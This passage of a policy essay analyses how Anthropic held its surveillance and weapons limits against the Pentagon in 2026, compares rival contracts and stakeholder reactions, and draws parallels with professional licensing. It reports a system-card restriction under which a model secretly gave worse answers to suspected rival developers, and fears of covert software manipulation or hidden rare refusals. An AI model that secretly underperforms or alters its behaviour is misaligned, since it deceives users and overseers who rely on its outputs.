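The government's case rests partly on democratic accountability. Voters choose the president, who appoints the secretary of war, and Congress can forbid a military practice it dislikes, but nobody elected Amodei. If a company can sell the armed forces an essential tool and keep some control over its lawful uses, the company's executives gain some of the power that the constitution gives to others. The majority in Washington accepted this argument, writing that balancing the technology's risks was up to the president and the secretary.

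The Pentagon also had a practical worry about relying on a supplier that might object. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the court record link this episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. But the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes a government lawyer who said officials feared that next time the company would "manipulate the software" instead of just complaining.

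Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model the Pentagon was already running, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before using it. The worry about future versions is more reasonable, because a military that wants better models has to keep accepting new ones from a company whose values shape the training. Testing would catch an obvious refusal, but it might miss one that appears only in rare circumstances.

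In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to a vendor that takes the business and reserves control over lawful uses. This is a good argument for switching suppliers, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do. It doesn't explain why companies with no military work involving Claude should have had to stop dealing with Anthropic.

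The argument also depends on how much "lawful" rules out. A Pentagon spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's two limits would hardly have restricted the department. But American agencies can legally buy much of the personal data that companies collect, such as the locations of people's phones, and AI makes it far easier to piece together somebody's life from that data. Anthropic wanted a limit that would apply even where the law had gaps, and the Pentagon objected to a private company setting one.

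### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Anthropic's main competitors agreed to allow all lawful uses, though their terms differed. xAI had reportedly accepted "all lawful use" on classified systems a few days before Hegseth's deadline. *Judge* (Huamani, 2026) notes that OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the president's order against Anthropic. In April, The Information reported that Google had signed a classified agreement covering "any lawful government purpose".

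| Terms | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's existing policy | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI, 28 February | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as existing law defines the limits | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires a human |
| OpenAI, amended 2 March | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Unchanged |
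| Google, April (as reported) | Not intended for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | Not intended for such weapons without appropriate human oversight |
| xAI, February (as reported) | No published limit beyond the law | No published limit beyond the law |

OpenAI's original wording was weak on surveillance. It named laws that already bound the Pentagon, such as the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and prohibited monitoring that went beyond them. An agency that lawfully bought location data could argue that this wasn't the "unconstrained" monitoring that the contract prohibited. After heavy criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a sentence saying that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and another extending this to commercially acquired data. OpenAI also said that intelligence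 agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services without a separate change to the contract. Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

The amended clause comes close to what Anthropic had asked for and goes further in one respect, because it isn't limited to mass surveillance. But it opens with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", which the government may read to mean that the law still sets the limit. The word "intentionally" could also allow the military to gather information about Americans while looking for something else.

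OpenAI accepted much weaker limits on weapons than Anthropic had wanted. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets. The Pentagon can change the directive, but OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so a later change wouldn't loosen the terms. Outsiders can't check this properly because OpenAI has published only excerpts of the contract.

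OpenAI put more trust in technical controls. It said its models would run only in the cloud, it would keep control of its safety filters, and engineers with security clearances would stay involved. These controls could block a use that a contract only prohibits, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone and called its assessment out of date.

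Google's reported agreement states the intended uses of Google's models but denies the company any right to veto lawful operational decisions. It also requires Google to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Without a veto, Google can do little to enforce the stated intentions, though ignoring them might embarrass an official.

Within days of breaking with Anthropic over a surveillance limit, the Pentagon agreed to a similar one with OpenAI. Officials may have cared most about the principle that the law sets the limits, which OpenAI conceded in its wording and Anthropic did not. Or they may have wanted to make an example of a company that had argued with them in public, as Lin found. Under either explanation, a quieter developer with more flexible wording might have kept much of the same protection while losing far less.

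### What made Anthropic hold

Anthropic had a public benefit charter, a trust, contracts containing the two limits, and a chief executive who believed in those limits. All four supported refusal, so it is hard to tell which mattered.

The contracts helped Anthropic because its limits were already in force. The Pentagon had to ask for a change, and Anthropic could refuse by not signing. But Anthropic was free to waive these limits, as it had agreed to waive most of its other limits. The contracts also couldn't protect the company from retaliation, since the government imposed the penalties through procurement law and the president's order.

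The charter would have protected the directors whether they refused or signed. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". But OpenAI's for-profit company has the same legal form, and it signed. So the charter at most allowed Anthropic's leaders to refuse, which they already wanted to do.

There is no public evidence that the trust played any part. Lin's account of the negotiations names Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and mentions no trustee or board vote. Amodei is a director, so at least one director took part. The others may well have discussed a decision this large, and the trustees may have given advice, but a court deciding whether the government had broken the law had little reason to record either. Trust-appointed directors became a majority only in April, seven weeks after the refusal. The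 trust could still have helped indirectly, because a chief executive who doesn't expect investors to control the board has less to fear from losing billions in revenue.

Amodei's own convictions have the most evidence behind them. He had written about AI-enabled surveillance and autonomous weapons before the deadline, he kept to the same two limits through three months of emails, and he offered to lose the customer rather than give them up. But his convictions are hard to separate from his company's reputation. Once he had published an essay calling for "bright red lines" and newspapers were covering the dispute, staff and customers would have seen any retreat. Schelling's point about publicly pledging one's reputation applies here, since each statement made any later concession more damaging.

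Another decision from the same week supports the view that the leaders' judgment was decisive. On 24 February, the day Hegseth set his deadline, Anthropic published the safety framework that dropped its promise to pause training. The charter, the trust and the chief executive were the same for both promises, but Anthropic kept only the military limits, which its leaders still believed in. They had come to think that the pause was a mistake. The promises also differed in other ways, since the pause was a burden that rivals didn't have, and dropping the limits would have been a visible surrender to a threat.

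Anthropic may also have expected to win in court, which would have lowered T, the expected penalty in the inequality between pressures and devices. If its leaders had put the chance of a $2 billion loss at 10 per cent, because they thought judges would block the order, T would have been only $200 million. Nobody has published what they expected. The government also said in a filing that the Pentagon would have feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have saved Anthropic. If the leaders suspected this, they had less reason to give in.

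One case isn't enough to separate these causes, because they were all present at once and the other developers differed from Anthropic in too many ways to serve as a comparison. Board minutes or the trustees' written advice would help. Much better evidence would come from a dispute in which management wanted to accept the government's terms and the trustees or directors objected. In February 2026 the chief executive wanted to refuse, so nobody had to use the charter or the trust to stop him from agreeing.

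## Reputation with staff, customers and investors

When a developer damages its reputation, customers can cancel, employees can resign, and investors can pay less for its shares or ask for stricter terms. They don't have to go to court, where they would need standing and proof of a breach, so they can punish a developer for things that no contract or charter covers. But nothing obliges them to act, and they may care about different things from the people a refusal policy protects.

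### When keeping a promise pays

Economists model this penalty as a repeated game, in which the same parties deal with each other again and again. A company that breaks a promise gains once, then earns less in every later year because people trust it less. Keeping the promise pays if

G < V ÷ r

G is the one-time gain from breaking the promise, and V is the yearly profit that depends on trust. The discount rate, r, measures how much less the company values money next year than money now. Dividing V by r gives R, the total future loss in today's money, which is the value of lost trust in the inequality between pressures and devices.

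Suppose that a forbidden contract would bring in $200 million in profit, and that trust in the refusal policy is worth $30 million a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, breaking the promise would cost the company

$30 million ÷ 0.10 = $300 million,

so it turns the contract down. Each row of the table below changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Value of the lost trust | Does the company keep its policy? |
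|---|---|---|
| As above | $300 million | Yes |
| The discount rate is 20 per cent | $150 million | No |
| Outsiders have only a 50 per cent chance of finding out | $150 million | No |
| Half of the lost business would stay, for want of an alternative | $150 million | No |
| People forgive the company after three years | $75 million | No |

A company that urgently needs cash has a high discount rate, and so does a manager who plans to leave soon. If a contract is classified, a breach is unlikely to be discovered. If every developer has accepted the same terms, an angry customer gains nothing by switching. Forgiveness weakens the binding most in this example, because most of the $300 million comes from losses many years ahead.

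### Customers

Consumers had an unusually clear choice after 27 February 2026, because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI had announced a deal within hours, and the two companies sell similar chatbots.

The immediate reaction from customers was strong. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives figures from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower. American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 per cent on 28 February compared with the day before, and from then until 3 March the average rate was three times that of the previous 30 days. Claude's American downloads rose 37 per cent on 27 February and another 51 per cent the next day, when the app reached the top of Apple's American app chart. On 2 March, Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

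Uninstalls can quadruple while nearly all users stay. Lee also reports that ChatGPT had only 2 per cent fewer daily users in the United States than in the previous week, and that its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's.

Monthly data give a better idea of how long the effect lasted. The table shows shares of daily users among the leading chatbot apps in the United States, from Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) and earlier briefs in the same series.

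| | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.5% | about 4% | 10% | 13.1% |
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 42% | 38.7% | 38.1% |

Claude's gain clearly outlasted the news. ChatGPT's loss is harder to attribute to the Pentagon deal because its share was already falling. According to Apptopia, it fell from 57 per cent in August 2025 to 42 per cent in February, an average of 2.5 points a month. It fell another 3.3 points in March. By June, ChatGPT's share was rising again, though it still had slightly fewer daily users than in May. Apptopia also found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5 per cent less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. Many of them therefore seem to have added Claude without giving up ChatGPT.

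ChatGPT uninstalls stayed high for longer. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) cites Sensor Tower figures showing that uninstalls were 413 per cent higher in March than a year earlier, and 132 per cent higher in April. ChatGPT had gained many users over that year, so some of the increase would have happened anyway.

Paid subscriptions to Claude also grew. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that the number of paying consumers rose by roughly 75 per cent between January and mid-May, based on card payments by about 28 million Americans. Growth continued after a spike in March. But eMarketer's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI*, which uses an earlier analysis by the firm that studied those payments, dates the steepest rise to between late January and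 the end of February, and lists new products and viral marketing as further causes. Claude had also climbed about a hundred places in Apple's chart by 22 February, two days before Hegseth set his deadline. The refusal probably sped up growth that was already under way.

Businesses had reasons to react differently from consumers. Government contracts bring in less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). But Nolan reports that the company warned the dispute might lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. A bank that builds its software on Claude may admire the refusal and still worry that the next dispute will interrupt its access.

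Overall, the public more clearly rewarded Anthropic for refusing than it punished OpenAI for accepting. Public reaction therefore helps a developer that wants to refuse but does much less to deter one tempted to give in.

### Staff

AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, so their employees should have a lot of influence. OpenAI's board gave way within days in 2023 when nearly the whole staff threatened to leave.

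On 26 February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". It urged both companies' leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). The Decoder counted 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI early on. By 10 March the total was nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026), and employees of both companies had filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits on Gemini.

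Altman said on 27 February that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits (Axios, *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). According to Hvylya, The Atlantic found that he was already negotiating OpenAI's own deal when he made such statements that week. Hours after he announced the deal, the letter had nearly 100 signatures from OpenAI employees.

OpenAI strengthened the contract's surveillance clause on 2 March. Staff may deserve some of the credit, but users were deleting the app and journalists were criticising the deal at the same time. The letter had also raised weapons, but the amendment did not change the weapons terms. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal and objected to both the surveillance and weapons uses. No public change to the weapons terms seems to have followed.

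Google's employees achieved less. Most signatories of the 2026 letter worked at Google, but they made up well under 1 per cent of its workforce, and in April the company reportedly accepted all lawful uses anyway. Google had abandoned Project Maven in 2018 after a protest that drew more signatures. The 2026 letter also expressed a "hope" that leaders would refuse, whereas OpenAI's staff in 2023 had threatened to leave for a named employer that was ready to hire them.

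The resignations that autumn were about the whole race to build more powerful AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September, writing that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). In early October David Robinson left OpenAI, saying it wasn't showing "the level of care" that AI needs (quoted in LampLighter, 2026, *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*).

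Coxon's warning changed the public debate. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention to AI risk, which grew when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Company policy changed less. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October share-offering documents to mean that the company accepts embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working within the company, but rules out a slowdown unless the whole industry takes part. It isn't clear whether the resignation led Anthropic to accept the evaluators. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have restored an abandoned promise or added a refusal because of these departures.

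A researcher who thinks that all the leading developers are reckless can't punish one by joining another, and leaving the industry means giving up access to the most advanced models and usually a great deal of money. Resignations also remove the people most likely to object next time, so a company that loses them a few at a time may find its remaining staff easier to satisfy.

### Investors

We can learn very little from share prices about how investors view restraint. Anthropic was still private in February 2026, when it refused the Pentagon and, in the same week, dropped its promise to pause training. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay written that June, notes that the company's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. Because the increase followed both decisions, it can't show that investors approved of either. Rapid revenue growth is a simpler explanation.

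The essay also tracks Anthropic's grade from SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how developers manage risk. SaferAI cut the grade from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, after the company replaced some numerical thresholds with vaguer ones, and to 1.7 a year later. Anthropic's valuation kept rising despite the cuts. But when the company reported that quarterly revenue had risen by 45 per cent, less than investors had become used to, its value on prediction markets fell by about 4 per cent, according to Mowshowitz.

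Analysts did pay attention to governance. Before the listing, PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic 8.0 for "governance optionality" and expected the share-offering documents to move that score to between 5.5 and 8.5. It wanted to know whether the founders would have voting control and whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep its status. Investors' interest in who controls a company does not necessarily extend to what its models refuse to do.

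No investor is publicly known to have offered a developer better funding terms for keeping a refusal policy. Some of Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers weaken its incentive to keep one. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that certain computing agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing some obligations could trigger defaults on others. In the repeated game, such terms raise the discount rate, because a company facing default can't wait years to benefit from being trusted. Anthropic isn't close to default. It had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's reckoning, against about $71 billion of commitments due in the following twelve months.

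The documents describe restraint partly as a business risk. Besides the harm from the Pentagon dispute, they warn that Anthropic's public positions might lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff, Stanciuc reports. The company still expects to continue its political advocacy.

These warnings are weak evidence of what investors believe. Lawyers have good reason to list every conceivable danger, since investors can sue over a material omission. By Mills's count, Anthropic's risk section runs to almost 70,000 words, compared with under 16,000 in Meta's. The warnings clearly didn't deter investors, who paid more for the shares than the planned price range. But there is no similar company without Anthropic's commitments to compare Anthropic with, so we can't tell whether the commitments lowered the price.

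### Whether a safety brand has more to lose

Anthropic relies on its reputation for safety more than its rivals do, so its V, the yearly profit that depends on trust, should be larger, and it should lose more by breaking a promise. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) interprets Claude's rise after the refusal as a sign that the company's mission fits its market better than critics had assumed. That supports the idea that customers reward a company for keeping a promise, but doesn't show that they would punish it for breaking one.

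On 24 February, in the same week, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Four days later Claude was the most popular free app on American iPhones. Many people who follow AI safety closely lost trust in the company, but the download figures, which are a rough test, show no sign that ordinary customers did. Customers uninstalled OpenAI's app instead, although its brand depended less on caution. OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon could be explained in a headline, and people who disliked it could switch to Anthropic, which had just refused one. Anthropic's rewritten safety framework was also public, but understanding what had changed meant comparing two long documents.

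*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* concludes that markets reward visible restraint, such as a refused contract, and ignore earlier decisions made during a model's development. On this view, a safety reputation can survive a series of quiet changes and might even make them easier, because people tend to give a trusted company the benefit of the doubt. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, accuses Anthropic of changing course in this way without clearly acknowledging it.

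But people sometimes notice quiet changes. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its 319-page system card, a document on the model's tests and safeguards, described a hidden restriction. If the model judged that somebody was using it to develop a rival's frontier system, it would deliberately give them worse answers without telling them. Researchers found the passage within hours, and one policy analyst called the restriction "secret sabotage". About a day later Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, but didn't remove it.

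Conditions for a penalty were unusually good in this case because Anthropic had published the details and the people affected were AI developers, who read system cards and can buy from its competitors. A classified exception that let one agency track people with Claude would meet neither condition, since it would not appear in a system card and the people tracked might not be customers.

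## How licences bind individual professionals, and their record under pressure

A researcher who resigns over a contract bears the consequences alone, and the company can hire someone else who doesn't mind the work. A professional licence can change this, because the public authority that permits someone to practise an occupation can also withdraw that permission. A doctor who breaks the profession's rules on an employer's orders risks losing the right to work as a doctor, and any replacement who follows the same orders runs the same risk.

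### What a licensing board can do

Each American state licenses its own doctors through a medical board. North Carolina's has 13 members, most of them clinicians, and the governor appoints all but two. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *NC General Statutes*, the board can respond to misconduct with anything from a letter of concern to revoking the doctor's licence. It can punish a breach of "the ethics of the medical profession" even if no patient was harmed and the doctor acted outside the state. Doctors must also report discipline by other states' boards, so they can rarely escape it by moving.

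An employer can't release a doctor from these duties. The North Carolina Medical Board's *Position Statements* (2026) remind doctors that their duty to follow the profession's standards and ethics "supersedes your employment relationship". The board also treats licensed managers as practising medicine if they direct colleagues' decisions about individual patients, so a manager who gives an improper order may face discipline too. Only licence holders may own a business that practises medicine, with exceptions for hospitals, charities and a few other bodies. Investors often get round such rules by owning a company that manages the practice, but they can't waive the doctors' duties either.

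An example with made-up figures shows how this affects a refusal. A clinic orders a doctor to do something that the board forbids. If she refuses, she loses her job and six months' pay, or $150,000. If she complies and the board revokes her licence, she will earn $200,000 a year less for the remaining 15 years of her career, or $3 million in total. She puts the chance of that at 10 per cent, so her expected loss from complying is

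0.10 × $3 million = $300,000,

and she refuses. A replacement with similar prospects would want at least $300,000 extra to take the risk. But if the board almost never acts, and the chance is only 1 per cent, the expected loss from complying falls to $30,000. The doctor is then better off obeying, unless her conscience stops her.

The licence works like the bet in Schelling's example, except that the employer can't pay the board to call it off. The licence also makes refusing less confrontational, because the doctor can cite the board's rule without accusing her employer of anything.

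### The medical profession's ban on executions

Executions by lethal injection require medical skills, such as finding a vein and judging whether the prisoner is unconscious, so prisons want doctors to help. The American Medical Association, the country's largest doctors' organisation, has considered such help unethical since 1980. *Capital Punishment* (2022), part of the association's ethics code, leaves opinions on the death penalty to each doctor but forbids any role in carrying it out. The ban covers starting an intravenous line, monitoring the prisoner's heart, giving technical advice and attending as a physician. A doctor may relieve a prisoner's suffering beforehand if the prisoner asks, and may certify the death once someone else has declared it. Few AI developers' refusal policies are nearly as specific about indirect help.

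The American Medical Association cannot take away a doctor's licence. Its heaviest penalty is expulsion, which doesn't stop anyone from practising. Alper's *The Role of State Medical Boards in Regulating Physician Participation in Executions* (2009) puts its membership at only about 20 per cent of American doctors. Enforcement is up to the state medical boards.

### The execution of Michael Morales

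In February 2006 California planned to execute Michael Morales for rape and murder. Like most states, it used one drug to make the prisoner unconscious, a second to paralyse him and a third to stop his heart. Morales's lawyers argued that if the first drug failed, he would be in agony but unable to show it. Judge Jeremy Fogel gave the state a choice between using only barbiturates, which are sedatives, and having someone trained in general anaesthesia confirm that Morales was unconscious.

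California first proposed the prison's warden for this job. A spokesman for the state's attorney general considered him qualified "to a lay-person standard", according to Human Rights Watch, but Fogel rejected the proposal. The state then found two anaesthesiologists, who withdrew hours before the execution. They had hoped to verify that it was humane, but called what the courts now asked of them "ethically unacceptable" (O'Reilly, 2006, *Controversial California ruling focuses on physician role in execution*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Morales v. Hickman* partly attributes their withdrawal to unclear language in the court opinions. Officials let the death warrant expire rather than attempt the execution with barbiturates alone.

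According to the Death Penalty Information Center, California has not scheduled an execution since. The two doctors are not solely responsible for that. Fogel ruled against the state's procedure that December after hearing more evidence, and the governor imposed a moratorium in 2019.

The two doctors seem to have refused out of conscience, and perhaps also because they worried about their colleagues' opinion. Fear of losing their licences probably played little part. In 1998 a California appeals court had ruled that doctors could not face discipline for taking part in executions, because state law provided for their involvement. Their refusal stopped the execution because Fogel had ruled out an untrained substitute and the state had only hours to find a trained one.

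### North Carolina's attempt at enforcement

In January 2007, North Carolina's medical board tried to enforce the ban. It announced that a doctor could be present at an execution, as state law required, but might face discipline for "any verbal or physical activity" that facilitated it. Prison officials sued in March, saying the threat had made it impossible to find doctors who would help (American Medical News, 2007).

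The officials wanted a court to remove the threat, so they had reason to make it sound decisive. The UNC School of Government also describes disputes over the state's injection method and over who had to approve its new procedure. Even so, this is the best evidence that a licence can influence doctors asked to take part in an execution. The board never disciplined anyone, but the possibility of discipline seems to have deterred the volunteers.

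The North Carolina Supreme Court ruled 4–3 against the board in 2009. The majority held that the board's policy "directly contravenes" the law requiring a doctor's presence, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. It also reasoned that the board could not override the legislature's law on executions because the legislature had created the board. The ruling removed the country's only board policy under which doctors could be punished for breaching the association's opinion, American Medical News (2009) reported. Executions did not resume after the ruling, because prisoners had other legal challenges under way. The legislature has since declared that "any assistance whatsoever" with an execution is not the practice of medicine.

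### Why boards have punished nobody

Doctors had helped with hundreds of executions in the United States by 2010, but no medical board had disciplined any of them for it (O'Reilly 2010). No case seems to have come to light since. Alper's survey of state laws found several obstacles to such discipline, and many states had more than one.

| Obstacle to discipline | How common it was in 2009 |
|---|---|
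| The state's medical ethics rules don't incorporate the association's code | 28 of 35 death-penalty states |
| The law on executions provides for a doctor's involvement | All but two death-penalty states |
| The law declares that lethal injection isn't medical practice | At least eight states |
| The law forbids boards to punish doctors who take part | Some states, with Illinois among the first |
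| The law or prison policy keeps the doctor's name secret | Many states |

Sawicki, in *Doctors, Discipline, and the Death Penalty*, warns that laws shielding doctors who take part in executions may weaken public confidence in the profession's independence. These laws also show how easily a government can protect people who do what it wants. Illinois passed its law after opponents of the death penalty asked the state's board to discipline any doctor who helped execute the serial killer John Wayne Gacy.

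The American Board of Anesthesiology, a private body that certifies specialists, got round these laws by deciding to revoke the certification of any anaesthesiologist who takes part in an execution. Many hospitals require certification, although it is not a licence, so losing it could badly damage a career. Medical Xpress' *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned, ethicists argue* (2011) describes the objection that a certifying body goes too far by revoking certification for this reason, even if a membership association may expel anyone it likes.

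Some doctors think the ban itself is wrong. David Waisel, an anaesthesiologist in Boston, argued that keeping skilled people away makes a botched execution more likely. Carlo Musso, who has assisted at executions in Georgia, compared the prisoner to a patient dying of cancer whom a doctor should not abandon. Alper has some sympathy with this view and doubts that boards should punish doctors who are trying to relieve pain. But the surgeon Atul Gawande interviewed a doctor who had agreed only to monitor prisoners' hearts. Because the doctor was in the room when things went wrong, he was soon placing intravenous lines too. His experience is a good argument for a rule that also forbids the smaller tasks.

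### A failed execution in Tennessee

On 21 May 2026 an execution team in Nashville spent more than an hour trying to place a backup intravenous line in Tony Carruthers, who had been convicted of three murders. Mark Fowler, a doctor under contract to the state, then tried and failed to put a line into a large vein in Carruthers's chest, and the governor called off the execution. NewsChannel 5 reported that Fowler had a licence but no hospital privileges, and that he had testified in 2025 that he had not placed such a line since leaving emergency medicine in 2013. A retired anaesthesiologist quoted in ABC News' *Complaint accuses doctor involved in failed Tennessee execution of violating ethics* (2026) said the long gap did not necessarily disqualify Fowler.

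In July Carruthers's sister filed a complaint against Fowler with the state's health department. Tennessee was one of the seven death-penalty states whose rules incorporated the association's ethics code in 2009, though only where the code doesn't conflict with state law. Her complaint could therefore be the first serious test of the ban before a board. The department keeps complaints confidential until it brings formal charges, so outsiders can't tell whether it is investigating.

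A ban that discourages most doctors but disqualifies none may leave the state with those who have the least to lose. One of the Tennessee critics, quoted by WPLN, described a "Hippocratic Paradox": the people best trained to carry out executions are the ones whose profession forbids it. Doctors and nurses in the state now want executions to go ahead without any medical professionals, if at all. Sweeney (2026) reported in *After Failed Execution, Health Workers Say State’s Rules Flout Medical Ethics* that nine Republican lawmakers have joined their call for a moratorium.

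### Psychologists and interrogations after 2001

Doctors had a clear rule against taking part in executions, but psychologists had no such rule about interrogations when the American government asked for their help after the attacks of September 2001. James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, two former Air Force psychologists, designed interrogation methods for the CIA that included waterboarding, and the agency paid their company $81 million. Other psychologists advised military interrogators at the Guantánamo Bay prison.

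The American Psychological Association, the profession's main body, gave psychologists little support for refusing. Its 2002 ethics code let a psychologist who could not resolve a conflict between ethics and the law follow the law, regulations or "other governing legal authority", which could include a military order. The association had been working on the code since before the September 11 attacks, but the clause suited the government. In 2005 an association task force concluded that psychologists could ethically advise interrogators if they took no part in torture or other cruel treatment. Six of its nine voting members had ties to the military or the intelligence agencies.

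In 2006 the American Psychiatric Association and the American Medical Association took a stricter line, telling doctors not to participate directly in interrogations. The Pentagon soon announced that it would prefer psychologists to psychiatrists as advisers, citing the professions' different positions. The psychiatrists' refusal did little to stop the work because another licensed profession could do it.

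Members of the psychologists' association voted in 2008 to keep psychologists out of prisons that violated international law or the US Constitution, except those working for the detainees or an independent human rights group. The association's leaders treated the vote as policy but not as an enforceable part of the ethics code.

In 2015 David Hoffman, a lawyer the American Psychological Association had hired to investigate, reported that its ethics director and other officials had colluded with the Pentagon to keep the association's ethical guidelines loose. He found that they did this largely to please the Pentagon, which employs many psychologists. Several of the people he criticised dispute his findings and sued for defamation. A month after the report, the association's governing council voted 157 to 1 to ban psychologists from national security interrogations.

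The ban had some effect, and no board had to punish anyone first. By the end of the year the military had reportedly withdrawn psychologists from interrogation work at Guantánamo, and the Pentagon then asked the association to reconsider. But the government gave up much less than it would have a decade earlier, because the CIA programme had ended in 2009 and few interrogations remained.

State boards could have acted sooner, since psychologists get their licences from the states and not from the association. Critics filed several complaints.

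| Psychologist | Board | What the board did |
|---|---|---|
| John Leso, an adviser at Guantánamo | New York | Declined to investigate, because it didn't regard advising interrogators as the practice of psychology |
| James Mitchell, the CIA contractor | Texas | Dismissed the complaint for lack of evidence |
| Larry James, a senior psychologist at Guantánamo | Louisiana | Found that the complaint came too late |
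| Larry James | Ohio | Declined to bring charges |

Like North Carolina's law on executions, New York's reasoning put the work outside the profession's legal definition, even though in both cases the government wanted these people for their professional training. A psychologist who challenged New York's decision in court lost because he lacked standing. The boards also had difficulty with evidence, much of which was classified. No board is known to have disciplined a psychologist over these interrogations. In 2017, Mitchell and Jessen settled a lawsuit brought by two former detainees and the family of a third, who had died in custody.

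### Engineers who don't need a licence

Engineering boards have been willing to end careers. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The engineers responsible for the design had approved a change to the walkways' supporting steel rods that doubled the load on some connections. Missouri revoked the licences of two of them.

State laws generally require a licensed engineer to approve the plans for a building like that. An engineer who thinks the plans are dangerous can refuse to approve them, and the developer must then find another licensed engineer who will risk their career by doing so. But most states have an "industrial exemption", which lets engineers work on their employer's products without a licence. By common estimates, about a fifth of American engineers are licensed.

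Engineers in exempt industries can object to a decision, but their approval often isn't required. In January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*, advised against launching in unusually cold weather. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. The launch did not need a licensed engineer's seal, so the engineers could not have stopped it by refusing to sign.

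Legislators sometimes narrow the exemption after a disaster. In September 2018, badly planned work on gas pipes north of Boston caused explosions and fires that killed one person. Massachusetts had not required a licensed engineer to approve such plans. It changed the law within months on the advice of federal investigators, who later recommended the same change to about thirty other states. A licensed reviewer might also have missed the mistake, but would at least have had a personal reason to look for it.

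### When a refusal holds

A licensed professional seems better able to refuse when the rule is clear, the board is willing to enforce it, no law conflicts with it, and no substitutes are readily available, but no case met all four conditions.

| Case | Clear rule | Willing board | No conflicting law | No ready substitutes | Did the refusal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morales, 2006 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
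| North Carolina, 2007–2009 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Apparently, until the court ruled |
| Tennessee, 2026 | Yes | Unknown | Doubtful | No | No, the state found a doctor |
| Interrogations before 2015 | No | No | Doubtful | No | No |

The Morales case suggests that a clear rule and a shortage of substitutes can be enough to make a refusal hold, even when nobody faces a penalty. This is more encouraging for professional ethics than for licensing, since the doctors' licences were never in danger. Four cases can't show how much each condition matters, particularly because the professions and tasks differed so much.

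Conflicting laws appear so often partly because the customer was a government. A state that wants doctors at its executions can also write the law that governs its medical board. A state board has even less power against the federal government, which can classify the evidence and employ people with licences from any state. Private employers have to lobby for exemptions, as manufacturers have done in engineering, so licences probably work better against commercial pressure. Medical boards typically discipline a few thousand doctors a year, many of them for things that paying patients or employers wanted, such as improper prescriptions. The difference between government and commercial pressure matters for proposals to license AI developers' staff, because some of the strongest pressure on those companies has come from the Pentagon.

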